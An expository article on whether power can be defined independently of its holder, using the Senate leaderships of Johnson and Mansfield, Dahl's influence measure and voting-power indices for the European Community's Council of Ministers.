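# Can Power Be Defined Independently of the Agent Who Holds It?

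## What it would mean for power not to depend on its holder

In the social sciences and philosophy, power is broadly the capacity to bring about or prevent effects that matter to people. Definitions differ in how much an observer must know about the holder, meaning the person, group, office, company or AI system that has the power. Under some definitions, the observer only needs to know the holder's position, such as an office, a number of votes or a place in a network. Under others, the observer must also know what the occupant wants, how capable the occupant is, or how other people will react. This difference matters to anyone comparing the power of two holders, and to legislators who want to attach duties to power before anyone has misused it, as some now do for companies that develop AI.

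### One office, two leaders

On 3 January 1961, U.S. Senate Democrats chose Mike Mansfield to succeed Lyndon Johnson as majority leader, the senator who manages the majority party's business on the floor. Johnson was about to become vice president and did not expect to lose much by the move. According to the U.S. Senate's *Lyndon Johnson Dethroned*, he believed his eight years of power as Democratic leader had come from his personality, not the job. He asked to keep his office suite, to keep his vote-counter Bobby Baker as party secretary, and to preside permanently over the caucus, the meeting of all the party's senators. The caucus granted the last request 46 to 17, but only after an angry speech against it and Mansfield's threat to resign. Johnson walked out humiliated and gave up trying to lead the Senate from outside.

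The formal powers stayed with the job. According to the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders*, the majority leader schedules bills, negotiates agreements that limit debate, and speaks first when several senators want the floor at once, which lets the leader offer amendments before anyone else. The Senate traces this priority in speaking to a 1937 precedent, so Johnson and Mansfield both had it.

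Lyndon Johnson and Mike Mansfield used the office of Senate majority leader very differently. Johnson pressed colleagues at close range with flattery, tears and hints of threat. Two reporters quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Lyndon B. Johnson* called this the "Johnson Treatment". Mansfield gave junior senators more responsibility, assigned office space by seniority and declined to trade committee seats for support. The U.S. Senate's *Mike Mansfield* adds that some senators wanted firmer leadership. Mansfield replied that he was no "tamer of Senate lions", according to the University of Delaware Library's *Senate Majority Leader*.

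Whether the Senate majority leader's power fell when Mansfield succeeded Johnson in January 1961 depends on how power is defined. If power is what rules and precedents give the leader, it did not change. If power is getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, as the political scientist Robert Dahl roughly defined it, then it probably fell. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate was changing too. Johnson began in 1955 with a majority of one. After the 1958 elections the Democrats went from 49 seats to 65, and he found the larger majority harder to hold together. Much of President Kennedy's programme stalled while Mansfield was leader, but soon after Johnson became president in November 1963, Mansfield was handling major bills every week, though his habits had not changed.

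Over a longer period, the office grew stronger while its rules changed little. Legislative Procedure's *Why Senators Surrendered Power to Party Leaders* argues that today's leader decides which bills and amendments the Senate will consider because ordinary senators defer to the leader in return for predictable schedules and fewer difficult votes. At least one rule did change in the 1970s, when the Senate lowered the vote needed to end a debate from two-thirds to three-fifths. But that change does not by itself explain why senators let someone else choose their amendments.

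### Four kinds of independence

Several things changed at once when Mansfield replaced Johnson, and someone who claims that power does not depend on its holder could be referring to any of them.

The weakest claim is that power is independent of its holder's *identity*, meaning that two holders with the same goals, skill and circumstances have the same amount of it. This is true of the right to speak first, but not of loyalty that followers feel towards a particular leader and would not transfer to an equally gifted successor.

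Independence from *goals* means the amount of power stays the same whether the holder wants a bill passed or blocked. Independence from *skill* means it stays the same whether the holder uses the position well or badly, so Johnson's gift for persuasion would not count toward his power. Independence from *what other agents do* is the most demanding claim, because the leader's power would have to be the same whether the chamber defers or rebels.

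We can find out which of these a definition has by keeping the position fixed, putting a new holder in it, and varying the four one at a time. The Senate never ran that experiment, so we cannot settle from the history what happened in 1961. But anyone can run it on a definition, and the method is the same for a country's vote in an international council, a steel company, a learning algorithm or the board of an AI firm. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that most definitions are circular, because saying that someone "can" do something already credits them with the power to do it, and that supposed definitions are usually sets of conditions for detecting power. That may be a philosophical defect, but it is convenient for the experiment because the conditions are the part we can vary.

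It is hard to think about power without thinking of somebody who wants something, but Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes the core of power as the capacity to obtain what one *might* want. Before the event, the test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, so the agent's actual wishes do not matter. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it. He would have got his way had he wanted to, and he could not give up the power without a change in the law.

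Yet a holder's actual goals can still affect their power through other people's expectations. In another of Abizadeh's cases, the owner of a giant corporation will move it to wherever taxes are lowest. The government knows what such owners want, so it keeps taxes low without the owner having to act. If everybody knew instead that the owner was too attached to the town to leave, the government might well raise the tax, even though the owner would have the same factories and the same legal right to move them. So a definition that counts this passive kind of power cannot be wholly independent of the holder's goals, even though it mentions only what the holder might want.

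### Power to and power over

There are two main kinds of definition, which differ in how they involve other people. *Power to* is the ability to bring outcomes about. Thomas Hobbes, for example, defined a person's power as their present means to obtain some future apparent good. *Power over* is the ability to affect what another agent does or can do. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) treats as the classic one. A leader uses *power to* when calling a bill from the calendar, and *power over* when getting a reluctant senator to vote for it.

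Many theorists treat "power over" as a case of "power to", since they count getting another person to act as an outcome. Parietti thinks this should be settled by now and gives most of the credit to the political philosopher Peter Morriss, though he notes that Morriss drew back somewhat in the second edition of his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg on the other side. They hold that the two phrases differ in meaning and that no single account should cover both.

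Whether power over is a kind of power to matters less for measurement than one might expect. Even if it is, a measure still has to account for the person subject to the power, whose wishes and alternatives affect how much the holder can get. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) defines an agent's power as the capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. Weber's formula leaves out the people who assist. Mansfield's busiest years are hard to describe without them, because a president on his side was also planning strategy and pressuring people.

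### Ability, exercise and resources

Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987, treats power as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and an ability is therefore distinct from its exercise. It is also distinct from what gives the holder that ability, such as money, votes, office or computing hardware, which Dahl called the base of power.

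The "exercise fallacy" is the mistake of equating power with its exercise. Parietti uses the label for a criticism that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made in 1962, that Dahl's approach could find power only where somebody visibly used it. An observer who reasoned this way would conclude that Mansfield could not trade committee seats for votes, when we know only that he did not. We also cannot conclude that he could have, because he never tried, and senators who had tolerated such bargains from Johnson might have refused them from him.

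The other mistake, which Morriss calls the "vehicle fallacy", is to equate power with the resources behind it. The standard illustration is whisky, which can intoxicate because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle of that power, but measuring it is not enough to predict what the drink will do to a particular drinker. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy so long as one measures resources in relation to other people's. What money can do, for instance, depends on how the rest of the money is distributed. The reply seems right, but Dowding accepts that it makes strategic considerations part of the concept of power itself. A measure of resources repaired in this way is no longer independent of the other agents.

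Morriss also distinguishes *ability*, what someone could do under suitable conditions, from *ableness*, what they can do in the conditions they actually face. A strong person has the ability to lift boulders, but lacks the ableness if the boulders lie on land whose owner keeps people out. In the Senate, a majority leader can in general call up a civil rights bill and bring it to a vote. But in 1957 southern senators fiercely opposed a strong bill, and Johnson feared that a long filibuster, an attempt to block a bill by endless debate, would split his party. He got a bill through by removing its key enforcement provisions.

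Researchers who study voting make a similar distinction between the power a voter has under the rules alone and the power the voter has given how everyone else is likely to vote. An ally or an opponent usually wants to know about ableness, meaning what someone can do in their actual circumstances, but it can change within a week. General ability is steadier and easier to compare, but the conditions for using it may never arise.

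### A small model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward, has terms that make some of these distinctions exact. Its basic model is the *Markov decision process*. Suppose a majority leader is handling a single bill. The leader is the *agent*. The bill is in one of three *states*: waiting, passed or dead. While it waits, the leader can take one of three *actions*. Calling a vote leads to "passed" with probability 0.6 and to "dead" with probability 0.4; withdrawing the bill kills it for certain; doing nothing leaves it waiting. These chances depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the bill got there, which is what the word "Markov" refers to. Once the bill has passed or died, nothing more happens.

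A *reward* is a number that the agent collects on reaching a state. A leader who wants the bill gets 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, and a leader who opposes it gets 1 if it dies. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "if the bill is waiting, call a vote". The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, and an *optimal* policy is one that makes this value as high as possible. (Most such models also use a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The example leaves it out.)

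The table gives the value of the waiting state for three leaders, first in the chamber just described and then in a more deferential one, where a vote succeeds nine times in ten.

| Leader | Vote passes with probability 0.6 | Vote passes with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the bill, follows the best policy | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Opposes the bill, follows the best policy | 1 | 1 |
| Wants the bill, always does nothing | 0 | 0 |

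All three occupy the same position, and the model does not represent their identities. The first two rows differ in the reward, which represents the leader's goals. The first and third differ in the policy, which reflects skill in choosing. The two columns differ in the transition probabilities. The other 99 senators enter the model only through these probabilities, not as agents with their own aims.

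Averaging over possible goals removes the dependence on any particular goal. If the leader is equally likely to want the bill or to oppose it, the best values average 0.8 in the first chamber and 0.95 in the second, so the two chambers still differ. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, which applies this idea to a great many possible rewards.

Skill is harder to place in a model than the table suggests. Johnson's talent lay more in changing how a vote would go than in knowing when to call it, and a modeller would have to include that talent in the probabilities, along with everyone else's conduct. Whether a measure is independent of skill can therefore depend on a modelling choice.

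### What a legal threshold needs

A legal threshold is a measured level at which duties or restrictions begin. A definition of power that serves historians well can be useless for setting one. Officials must be able to measure power in advance, because the duty is meant to apply before harm occurs. They must also be able to compare holders, so that two companies with the same score fall under the same rule. And a holder must not be able to lower its score easily while keeping its power.

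The usual evidence of power does poorly on the first criterion. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, treats power as an underlying trait that researchers infer from four imperfect indicators: who benefits, who governs, who wins disputes, and who has a reputation for power. Winning disputes comes closest to the formal definition, but researchers can see it only after the dispute, and some of the decision may stay hidden even then. Officials can see beforehand who governs, but Domhoff warns that people in leading positions sometimes have only formal authority.

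For example, Johnson had a heart attack on 2 July 1955, and Earle Clements of Kentucky served as acting leader until the session ended a month later. While Johnson recovered, he relied on Baker, who arranged to postpone legislation until Johnson could return. A duty attached to the formal floor leader would have fallen on Clements that July.

Domhoff's solution is to use several indicators of power and trust the result when they agree. This suits a researcher, who can report that the indicators disagree, but an official still has to decide whether a company is over the threshold. Using several indicators does have another advantage, which is that a holder of power may find it harder to lower several scores than one.

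A company's power score would be easier to check if it didn't depend on the company's goals or skill. A company could lower a score based on goals by misdescribing what it wants, and a score based on demonstrated skill would give it a reason to do badly in tests. But leaving both out would give Johnson and Mansfield the same score. A different problem arises if a threshold is set on a company's share of some resource, which is the sort of relational measure that Dowding recommends. The amount a company needs to reach the threshold would change with its competitors' holdings, so it could cross the threshold without growing, just because a rival had closed.

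## Ranking United States senators: Dahl's measure of influence

Officials can compare the power of two companies only if someone can quantify power. Robert Dahl tried to quantify it in 1957, with the U.S. Senate as his test case. In words, he defined the power of one party, A, over another, B, as how far A can get B to act in ways that B would not otherwise have acted. Parietti notes that this may still be the standard definition in political science.

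### From a traffic policeman to a formula

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends cars left at a junction where most would otherwise go straight does have power over the drivers.

Dahl describes A's power over B in four parts. The *base* is everything A can draw on. A president dealing with a senator has patronage, the veto, a following among voters and perhaps charm. The *means* are what A does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The *scope* is the range of responses A can get, such as passing a bill or letting a veto stand. The *amount* is how much A's action changes the probability of a response. The base includes both powers of the office, such as the veto,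 which the next president inherits, and personal traits such as charm.

Dahl writes the amount as M, from the German *Macht*:

M = P(B responds, given that A acts) − P(B responds, given that A does not act)

Suppose the Senate would vote for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president asked for it on national television, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. M is the difference the broadcast makes, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. This result applies only to this means and this scope, so it doesn't measure the effect of a veto threat or the president's power over foreign policy.

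M is 1 when B always responds if A acts and never responds if A doesn't. It is 0 when A's action makes no difference. It can also fall below zero, which Dahl calls negative power. For example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son, who would otherwise have stayed, goes swimming. The political scientist William Riker observed in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) that a father who knows this can still get what he wants by asking for the opposite. So a negative M is also a kind of influence, and only an M of zero means A has none.

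### What the formula needs to know about the holder

Dahl remarks that M is independent of A's intent. The formula includes an act and a response, but not what A hoped to achieve. An analyst must decide which response to count, but it need not be the one A wanted. Dahl's example measures how much more likely Congress is to defeat a bill when the president includes it in the legislative programme, so a positive score would mean that the president's support hurts the bill's chances.

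M depends on skill. One of Dahl's examples is Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that two-thirds of Democratic senators will support federal aid to education. Dahl, a professor at Yale, could do nothing to change that probability. If Johnson backed the measure with "all his skill of maneuver", it might rise to 0.8, which gives him an M of 0.2. A less persuasive successor in the same office would have a lower M.

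A leader's score, M, also depends on how the other senators are already inclined to vote. If they had already been 95 percent likely to support a bill, no leader could have scored more than 0.05. M is therefore an awkward guide to Mike Mansfield's busiest years as leader, because his score for a bill would be lower the more willing the Senate already was to pass it.

Dahl allows the holder of power to be a group, an office or a government as well as a person, but he requires A's act to come before B's response. His example of a corporation shows why the order matters. Whenever the president announces a policy, the top officials comply at once, but every one of these policies turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. An observer who began with the announcement would credit the president with the sales chief's influence.

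### Thirty-four senators

To try the idea on real people, Dahl drew on a 1956 paper he wrote with James March and David Nasatir. They ranked the 34 senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, a group that excludes both Johnson and Mansfield. They made one ranking for foreign policy and another for tax and economic policy, using votes from the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*.

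In principle a senator can do three things before a vote: work for the bill, work against it, or do nothing. Dahl would measure a senator's influence in favour of bills as the probability that the Senate passes a bill the senator works for, minus the probability that it passes one on which the senator does nothing. Influence against bills is the probability of passage when the senator does nothing, minus the probability when the senator works against. When we add the two, the "does nothing" terms cancel:

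M* = P(passes, given that the senator works for it) − P(passes, given that the senator works against it)

The cancellation was convenient because nobody had recorded what senators did before votes. The researchers had only the roll calls, the official lists of who voted which way, so they treated a senator's vote as evidence of what the senator had done beforehand. A roll call does not show which senators had made no effort either way.

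For the published rankings, the researchers used a variant that compares senators in pairs. In the ordinary case, the comparison depends on the bills on which the two disagreed. As an invented example, suppose the Senate passed 70 percent of the bills that Walter George favoured and William Knowland opposed, but 40 percent of those that Knowland favoured and George opposed. George would then rank higher. Of the 561 possible pairs, the researchers tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax.

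The two rankings differ a great deal, as these four senators show.

| Senator | Foreign policy | Tax and economic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walter George | 5th | 1st |
| Warren Magnuson | tied 1st | tied 27th |
| Eugene Millikin | tied 23rd | 2nd |
| Pat McCarran | 34th | 7th |

Only George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the top third on both. Dahl thought the results were roughly what a well-informed observer would expect, and some do look like effects of a senator's position in the Senate. Six of the senators had spent five years or more on the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills, and five of them were in the top third on tax. But we would see the same pattern if committee members mostly voted for bills that they had already shaped to their liking and that were going to pass anyway.

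### The chameleon

Dahl saw a worse problem in his own method. A senator who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it can get the highest possible score without influencing anybody. If the Senate passes 60 bills out of 100 and this senator always guesses right, the Senate passes every bill the senator votes for and none that the senator votes against, so M* is 1 − 0 = 1. In the paired comparison, the senator also wins every disagreement with every colleague. Dahl calls this senator a chameleon and says that here the Senate has power over the senator.

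A "satellite" is a chameleon who follows one colleague. Dahl supposes that Hoey copied George, though he stresses that he has no evidence for this. Hoey would then rank as high as George without changing any votes.

A senator can benefit from this error without being calculating, because someone who sincerely agrees with the majority on most bills will also be on the winning side most of the time. As Lukes and Haglund report in *Power and Luck* (2005), the political theorist Brian Barry calls the probability of getting what you want without trying *luck*, and the increase in that probability if you do try *decisiveness*. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful. Roll calls record luck and decisiveness together, whereas M is meant to isolate decisiveness by subtracting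 what would have happened anyway.

So the formula does not cause the problem. If we knew what the chameleon had done before each of the 100 votes, we would enter "nothing" every time. With no bills that the senator had worked for or against, there would be no basis for a high score. If a senator is a chameleon on only some votes, Dahl would discard those and estimate influence from the rest.

Even a complete diary of each senator's lobbying would not be enough. A senator might work hard, but only for bills that were certain to pass. The Senate would then pass a higher share of those bills than of the others, and the difference would look like influence. Dahl guards against this when he introduces M. In his example, he threatens to fail a student who does not read a book over the holidays, and the probability that the student reads it rises from 0.01 to 0.99. He assumes that nothing else relevant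 in the student's surroundings has changed. To meet that condition in the Senate, a researcher would need to know how the other senators intended to vote before anyone tried to persuade them, and how they voted afterwards.

### Data that come closer

Party leaders in the House of Representatives were already collecting some such observations, though Dahl doubted that they would ever exist in large numbers. Shortly before an important vote, the leaders privately asked their members whether they would vote yes or no, were leaning one way, or were undecided. On 7 April 1965, for example, Democratic leaders asked about the Medicare bill, which the House passed the next day. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans gathered these polls from former leaders' papers. His archive, *Whip Counts* (2012), covers more than 650 of them, with nearly 150,000 records of individual members' positions. The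 Democratic counts run from 1955 to 1986, starting just after the period Dahl studied.

*Unbundling Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2018) uses the counts from 1977 to 1986 to separate what members wanted from what their parties got them to do. A member's change from telling the leaders "no" to voting "yes" is the kind of evidence that M requires. The paper estimates that party discipline accounts for about 40 percent of the polarisation in House votes in those years. It also calculates that some major bills, including the Reagan tax cut of 1981, would have failed or lost substantial support without that discipline.

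These estimates are for whole parties, though, and do not show how much any one leader contributed. They also assume that members mostly told their leaders the truth. Canen and colleagues argue that they did, because the two sides dealt with each other constantly and leaders would hardly have kept taking polls that took effort if the answers were worthless. A member might still have said "yes" in the poll because of pressure the week before, and the count would then miss some of the party's influence.

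Researchers who have only voting records still face Dahl's difficulty. In January 2015, 25 House Republicans voted against John Boehner, their party's leader, for Speaker. Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, found that 23 of them scored at least as high on voting with their party as the members who supported Boehner. Such scores cannot distinguish members who vote with their party because they agree with it from those who do so despite disagreeing. Ramey therefore uses leaders' speeches on the House floor to identify votes on which the leaders wanted a particular result, but leaders spoke on only about one vote in twenty.

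### Baldwin's defence, and a gap in it

Dahl ends his article with a dialogue between an "operationalist" and a "conceptual theoretician." The operationalist says that if every study has to measure something different, we should drop the word "power" and speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on. The theoretician answers that the general concept lets us see what is wrong with each measure. The example of the chameleon supports the theoretician's answer. If influence were simply whatever the roll-call ranking measured, the chameleon would be the most influential member of the Senate, and nobody could call that result a mistake.

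The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, defends Dahl with the same distinction between a definition and a measure. He replies that Bachrach and Baratz were attacking only one of six working measures in *Who Governs?*, Dahl's 1961 book on New Haven, and that Dahl's 1957 definition is much broader. He adds that even Steven Lukes, another well-known critic, later conceded that the definition is broad.

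The reply works for the verbal definition but less well for the conditions that Dahl attached to it. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl excluded influence through anticipated reactions by requiring a positive act from A and a demonstrable connection between A and B. Suppose senators drop a tax bill because they expect George to oppose it. George has done nothing, so there is no act whose effect M could measure. Baldwin reports that a later book by Nagel influenced Dahl to change his definition in 1976, so that A's *preferences* could be what changes B's behaviour. The new definition covers George's case, but an observer now has to know what George wants, or at least what others think he wants. This makes it less independent of the holder's goals than the original, which considered only acts.

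Baldwin also argues that Dahl's definition does not cover accidental influence, because the word "get" implies a purpose. He is probably right about ordinary English. But M has no such restriction, and Dahl says explicitly that it is independent of intent. Someone who changes a vote by accident therefore has power under the formula, but not under the definition as Baldwin reads it.

### Why there is no single scale

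Even with perfect data, M can rank two people only if they seek comparable responses from comparable people. Dahl could be nearly certain of getting ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought one could not say who had more power unless one was willing to treat the students and the drivers as in some sense comparable.

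Power holders can be compared on the scope of the responses, the number of people who respond, and the change in probability. If two of these are equal, we can compare holders on the third, but only the change in probability has a natural order. For scope, the strictest rule Dahl considers is that A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains every response in B's and at least one more. This *inclusion order* spares us from judging which responses matter more, but it leaves most pairs unranked. If one father can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, and a neighbour can get his son to bring him breakfast in bed, neither father's scope contains the other's. Counting responses would put the first father ahead by two to one, but only by treating brushing one's teeth as equal to serving breakfast. Counting respondents raises the same difficulty, since the support of 49 undergraduates for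 a bill does not count for as much as that of 49 senators.

Dahl therefore left "comparable" undefined. Researchers have to say what they will treat as comparable and justify it by the purpose of the study, which might call for all Senate votes or only foreign policy votes that involve large appropriations. Any general rule would have to include a judgement about which outcomes matter. For example, whether Magnuson or McCarran was the more powerful senator overall depends on how much weight we give foreign policy relative to tax, and M does not supply the weights. A legislature that based a duty on a measure like this would have to choose the weights itself.

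### Three people, five definitions

Riker doubted that a better formula would settle these disagreements. He compared Dahl's measure with four others, proposed by March, by the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, and jointly by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik. He then imagined three people who have equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another, as might happen in a committee that votes in secret without discussion.

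| Definition | What counts as power | Result for each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | The chance of casting the deciding vote | 1/3 |
| March | The ability to narrow the range of outcomes | Equal to the others, with no number |
| Dahl | The change in the probability of another's response | 0 |
| Cartwright | The strongest net push one can give another person | 0 |
| Karlsson | The gap between the best and worst rewards one can give another person | 0 |

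Riker calls power over outcomes "ego-oriented" and power over people "other-oriented". Shapley and Shubik define power so that the members' shares always add up to 1, so it can move from one person to another but cannot disappear. Under the definitions of Dahl, Cartwright and Karlsson, a group may have no power in it at all.

Riker traces the difference to two ideas of cause. People who ask how a president can control Congress want a recipe, meaning steps the president can take to produce the result. People who ask why a bill passed want all the conditions that were necessary and sufficient for it, including those nobody could manipulate. Riker admits his first impulse was to banish the concept of power altogether, but he settles for asking each theorist to state which idea of cause a definition relies on. He also recommends that the usual definition focus more on outcomes.

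His example is a little unfair to Dahl, because the zeros depend on taking the other *individuals* as the respondents, whereas the respondent in the Senate study was the Senate as a whole. Suppose we treat the three-person committee the same way, it decides by majority, and the other two members vote independently, each equally likely to vote for or against. A motion then passes with probability 3/4 when the first member votes for it and 1/4 when that member votes against it, so M* is 1/2 for each of the three. But this figure depends on how the others vote. If the other two always vote together, the first member can never change the result, and M* drops to 0. Shapley and Shubik would still give that member 1/3, because their calculation uses only the voting rule.

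## Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers: power read from the rules

Shapley and Shubik can give each committee member 1/3 without asking how anyone votes because they use a *power index*, a formula that scores each member using only the number of votes each member has and the number needed to pass a proposal. The score represents a priori voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding the result, computed from the voting rule alone. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the U.S. Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin realised that a state with twice the votes need not have twice the power, and feared that large states would dominate the House of Representatives by voting as blocs. He had no real grounds for complaint, since power in that House would have been almost exactly proportional to votes,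 but power in the European Economic Community was not proportional to votes.

### A vote that could not matter

The Community began in 1958 with six member states, whose governments made decisions in the Council of Ministers. When the Council decided by qualified majority, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes.

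A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes between them. But the other five countries each had an even number of votes, so no group of them could total 11. Luxembourg could therefore never affect the result, whatever it wanted and however the others voted.

After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the four large members had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2. A Commission proposal needed 41 of the 58 votes, about 71 percent, as before. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but it could now decide a vote if the other supporters had 39 or 40. Five groups of the other countries have exactly 40 votes (the four large members together, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands), and none has 39. Napel and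 Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, credit this finding to a 1985 article by Steven Brams and Paul Affuso.

Napel and Widgrén write that the original treaty gave Luxembourg too little weight ever to be decisive. That is true of votes on Commission proposals, but Article 148 had a second rule for other qualified-majority decisions, which required the 12 votes to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy had enough votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Where the treaty required unanimity, Luxembourg had a veto like every other member.

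### From a rule to a score

The two best-known indices both measure how often a voter is decisive, but they count differently. The *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* is the probability that a member's vote decides the result if every other member tosses a fair coin to choose between yes and no. We can leave Luxembourg out when scoring the others in 1958, because its vote never affects the result. Belgium is decisive when the other supporters have 10 votes, which means two of the three large countries and the Netherlands. That happens in 3 of the 16 ways the other four can vote, so Belgium scores 3/16. By the same method, France scores 5/16.

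In the *Shapley-Shubik index*, the members declare their support one after another in a random order. The member whose votes bring the total to at least 12 is the *pivot*, and a member's score is the fraction of orders in which it is the pivot. Belgium is the pivot when exactly two large countries and the Netherlands have gone before it. This happens in 18 of the 120 orders of the five countries, so Belgium scores 0.15.

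The table gives both scores for votes on Commission proposals.

| Member | Votes, 1958 | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Votes, 1973 | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 0.313 | 0.233 | 10 | 0.207 | 0.179 |
| Britain | – | – | – | 10 | 0.207 | 0.179 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 5 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Denmark, Ireland (each) | – | – | – | 3 | 0.082 | 0.057 |
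| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Luxembourg's gain disappears under the second rule, so measuring power from the rules requires considering all of them. In 1958, when the second rule required at least four members, Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf score was 1/32. In 1973, when it required at least six, the score was 8/256, which is also 1/32.

### What the coin tosses assume

A power index is the clearest example of a definition of power that ignores who holds it. If Luxembourg elects a new government with different aims and less skilled diplomats, its score does not change. The index also treats the country as a single voter, so it does not matter who in the government decides how to vote.

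But any score other than zero depends on an assumption about how the *other* members vote. The coin tosses make members vote independently, with every combination of votes equally likely. If Belgium and the Netherlands always voted together while the other countries still tossed coins, France would be decisive in 3 cases out of 8, and its score would rise from 0.313 to 0.375 with no change in the rules. Luxembourg's zero in 1958 is firmer than any other figure in the table because it holds however the others vote.

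Lionel Penrose, the British scientist who first proposed the measure in 1946, admitted that real voters are not indifferent. As Felsenthal and Machover report, he argued that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions, so votes are more random than they seem to the voter. This is a reasonable defence of using the measure to assess a rule that will last for decades, but it is weak for an imminent decision such as next week's vote on farm prices.

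Penrose also used coin tosses to work out how much power each country should have in a world assembly. One citizen's chance of deciding a national vote falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters. If delegates follow their national majorities, a country with 100 times as many voters therefore needs ten times as much power in the assembly to give each citizen the same influence. In 2002 Napel and Widgrén found that the Council's weights roughly followed this rule, except for Germany's and Luxembourg's.

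### Influence or a share of the prize

Penrose's work went almost unnoticed, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the measure in 1965. By then Shapley and Shubik had published their index, which came from the theory of how cooperating players might divide their winnings. Shapley wrote of voting that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Felsenthal and Machover argue that people have confused two ideas of power ever since. *Power as influence* is a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. *Power as a share of a prize* is the part of a fixed reward that a voter can expect if the winning side divides it up.

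In Riker's committee of three, each member's influence is 1/2 under majority rule but only 1/4 under unanimity, because under unanimity a member is decisive only if the other two both vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each member 1/3 under both rules, because three equal members can expect equal shares of a prize.

The sociologist James Coleman pointed out in 1971 that most votes commit everyone to a course of action rather than divide up a prize. The good and bad effects of that action also reach people who voted against it. Coleman seems right about the Council, where a fisheries regulation applies to every member. Voting on who gets which ministry in a coalition government would be closer to Shapley and Shubik's model.

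Confusing a country's chance of deciding a vote with its share of everyone's influence can produce false puzzles. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis noticed that four Mediterranean governments in the 15-member Council had scores adding up to about 0.32, but would score only 0.247 if they voted as a bloc. They asked why governments would form a bloc that reduced their power. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover reply that these scores measure shares of influence. The bloc's chance of deciding a vote would be 0.355, slightly more than the sum of the four countries' separate chances, 0.325. (Even that sum means little, since several countries can be decisive in the same vote.) The bloc's share would fall because other countries would gain influence too.

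### Garrett and Tsebelis's objection

Garrett and Tsebelis also had a more serious complaint, and in 2001 they called for a moratorium on studies that used power indices. They argued that the indices leave out both the procedures of the European Union, the Community's successor, and the preferences of its members. The Commission drafts proposals and the European Parliament may amend them, but the usual calculations cover only the final vote in the Council. Members' preferences also make some coalitions much more likely than others. Britain, for example, tended to take extreme positions, while Germany was usually nearer the centre.

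In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis also deny that treating all possibilities as equally likely is a neutral way to handle ignorance, because the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the possible outcomes are "reform" and "no reform", for instance, each has a probability of 1/2. If we divide reform into "mild" and "drastic", the probability of "no reform" drops to 1/3, though we have learned nothing new.

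Felsenthal and Machover answer that people who design a constitution *should* ignore the present members' preferences. Governments change, and countries that disagree about fishing may agree about something else. This justifies using an index to compare voting rules but not to explain who got their way in a particular negotiation, and Garrett and Tsebelis are right about that second use.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's (2011) point about procedure needs a different answer, because the right to make proposals is itself part of the rules. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, they consider a Commission that makes a proposal, which any one of five governments can veto. The standard indices give each of the six players 1/6 because all six must agree, even though only the Commission chooses what they vote on.

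### An agenda setter and a reluctant government

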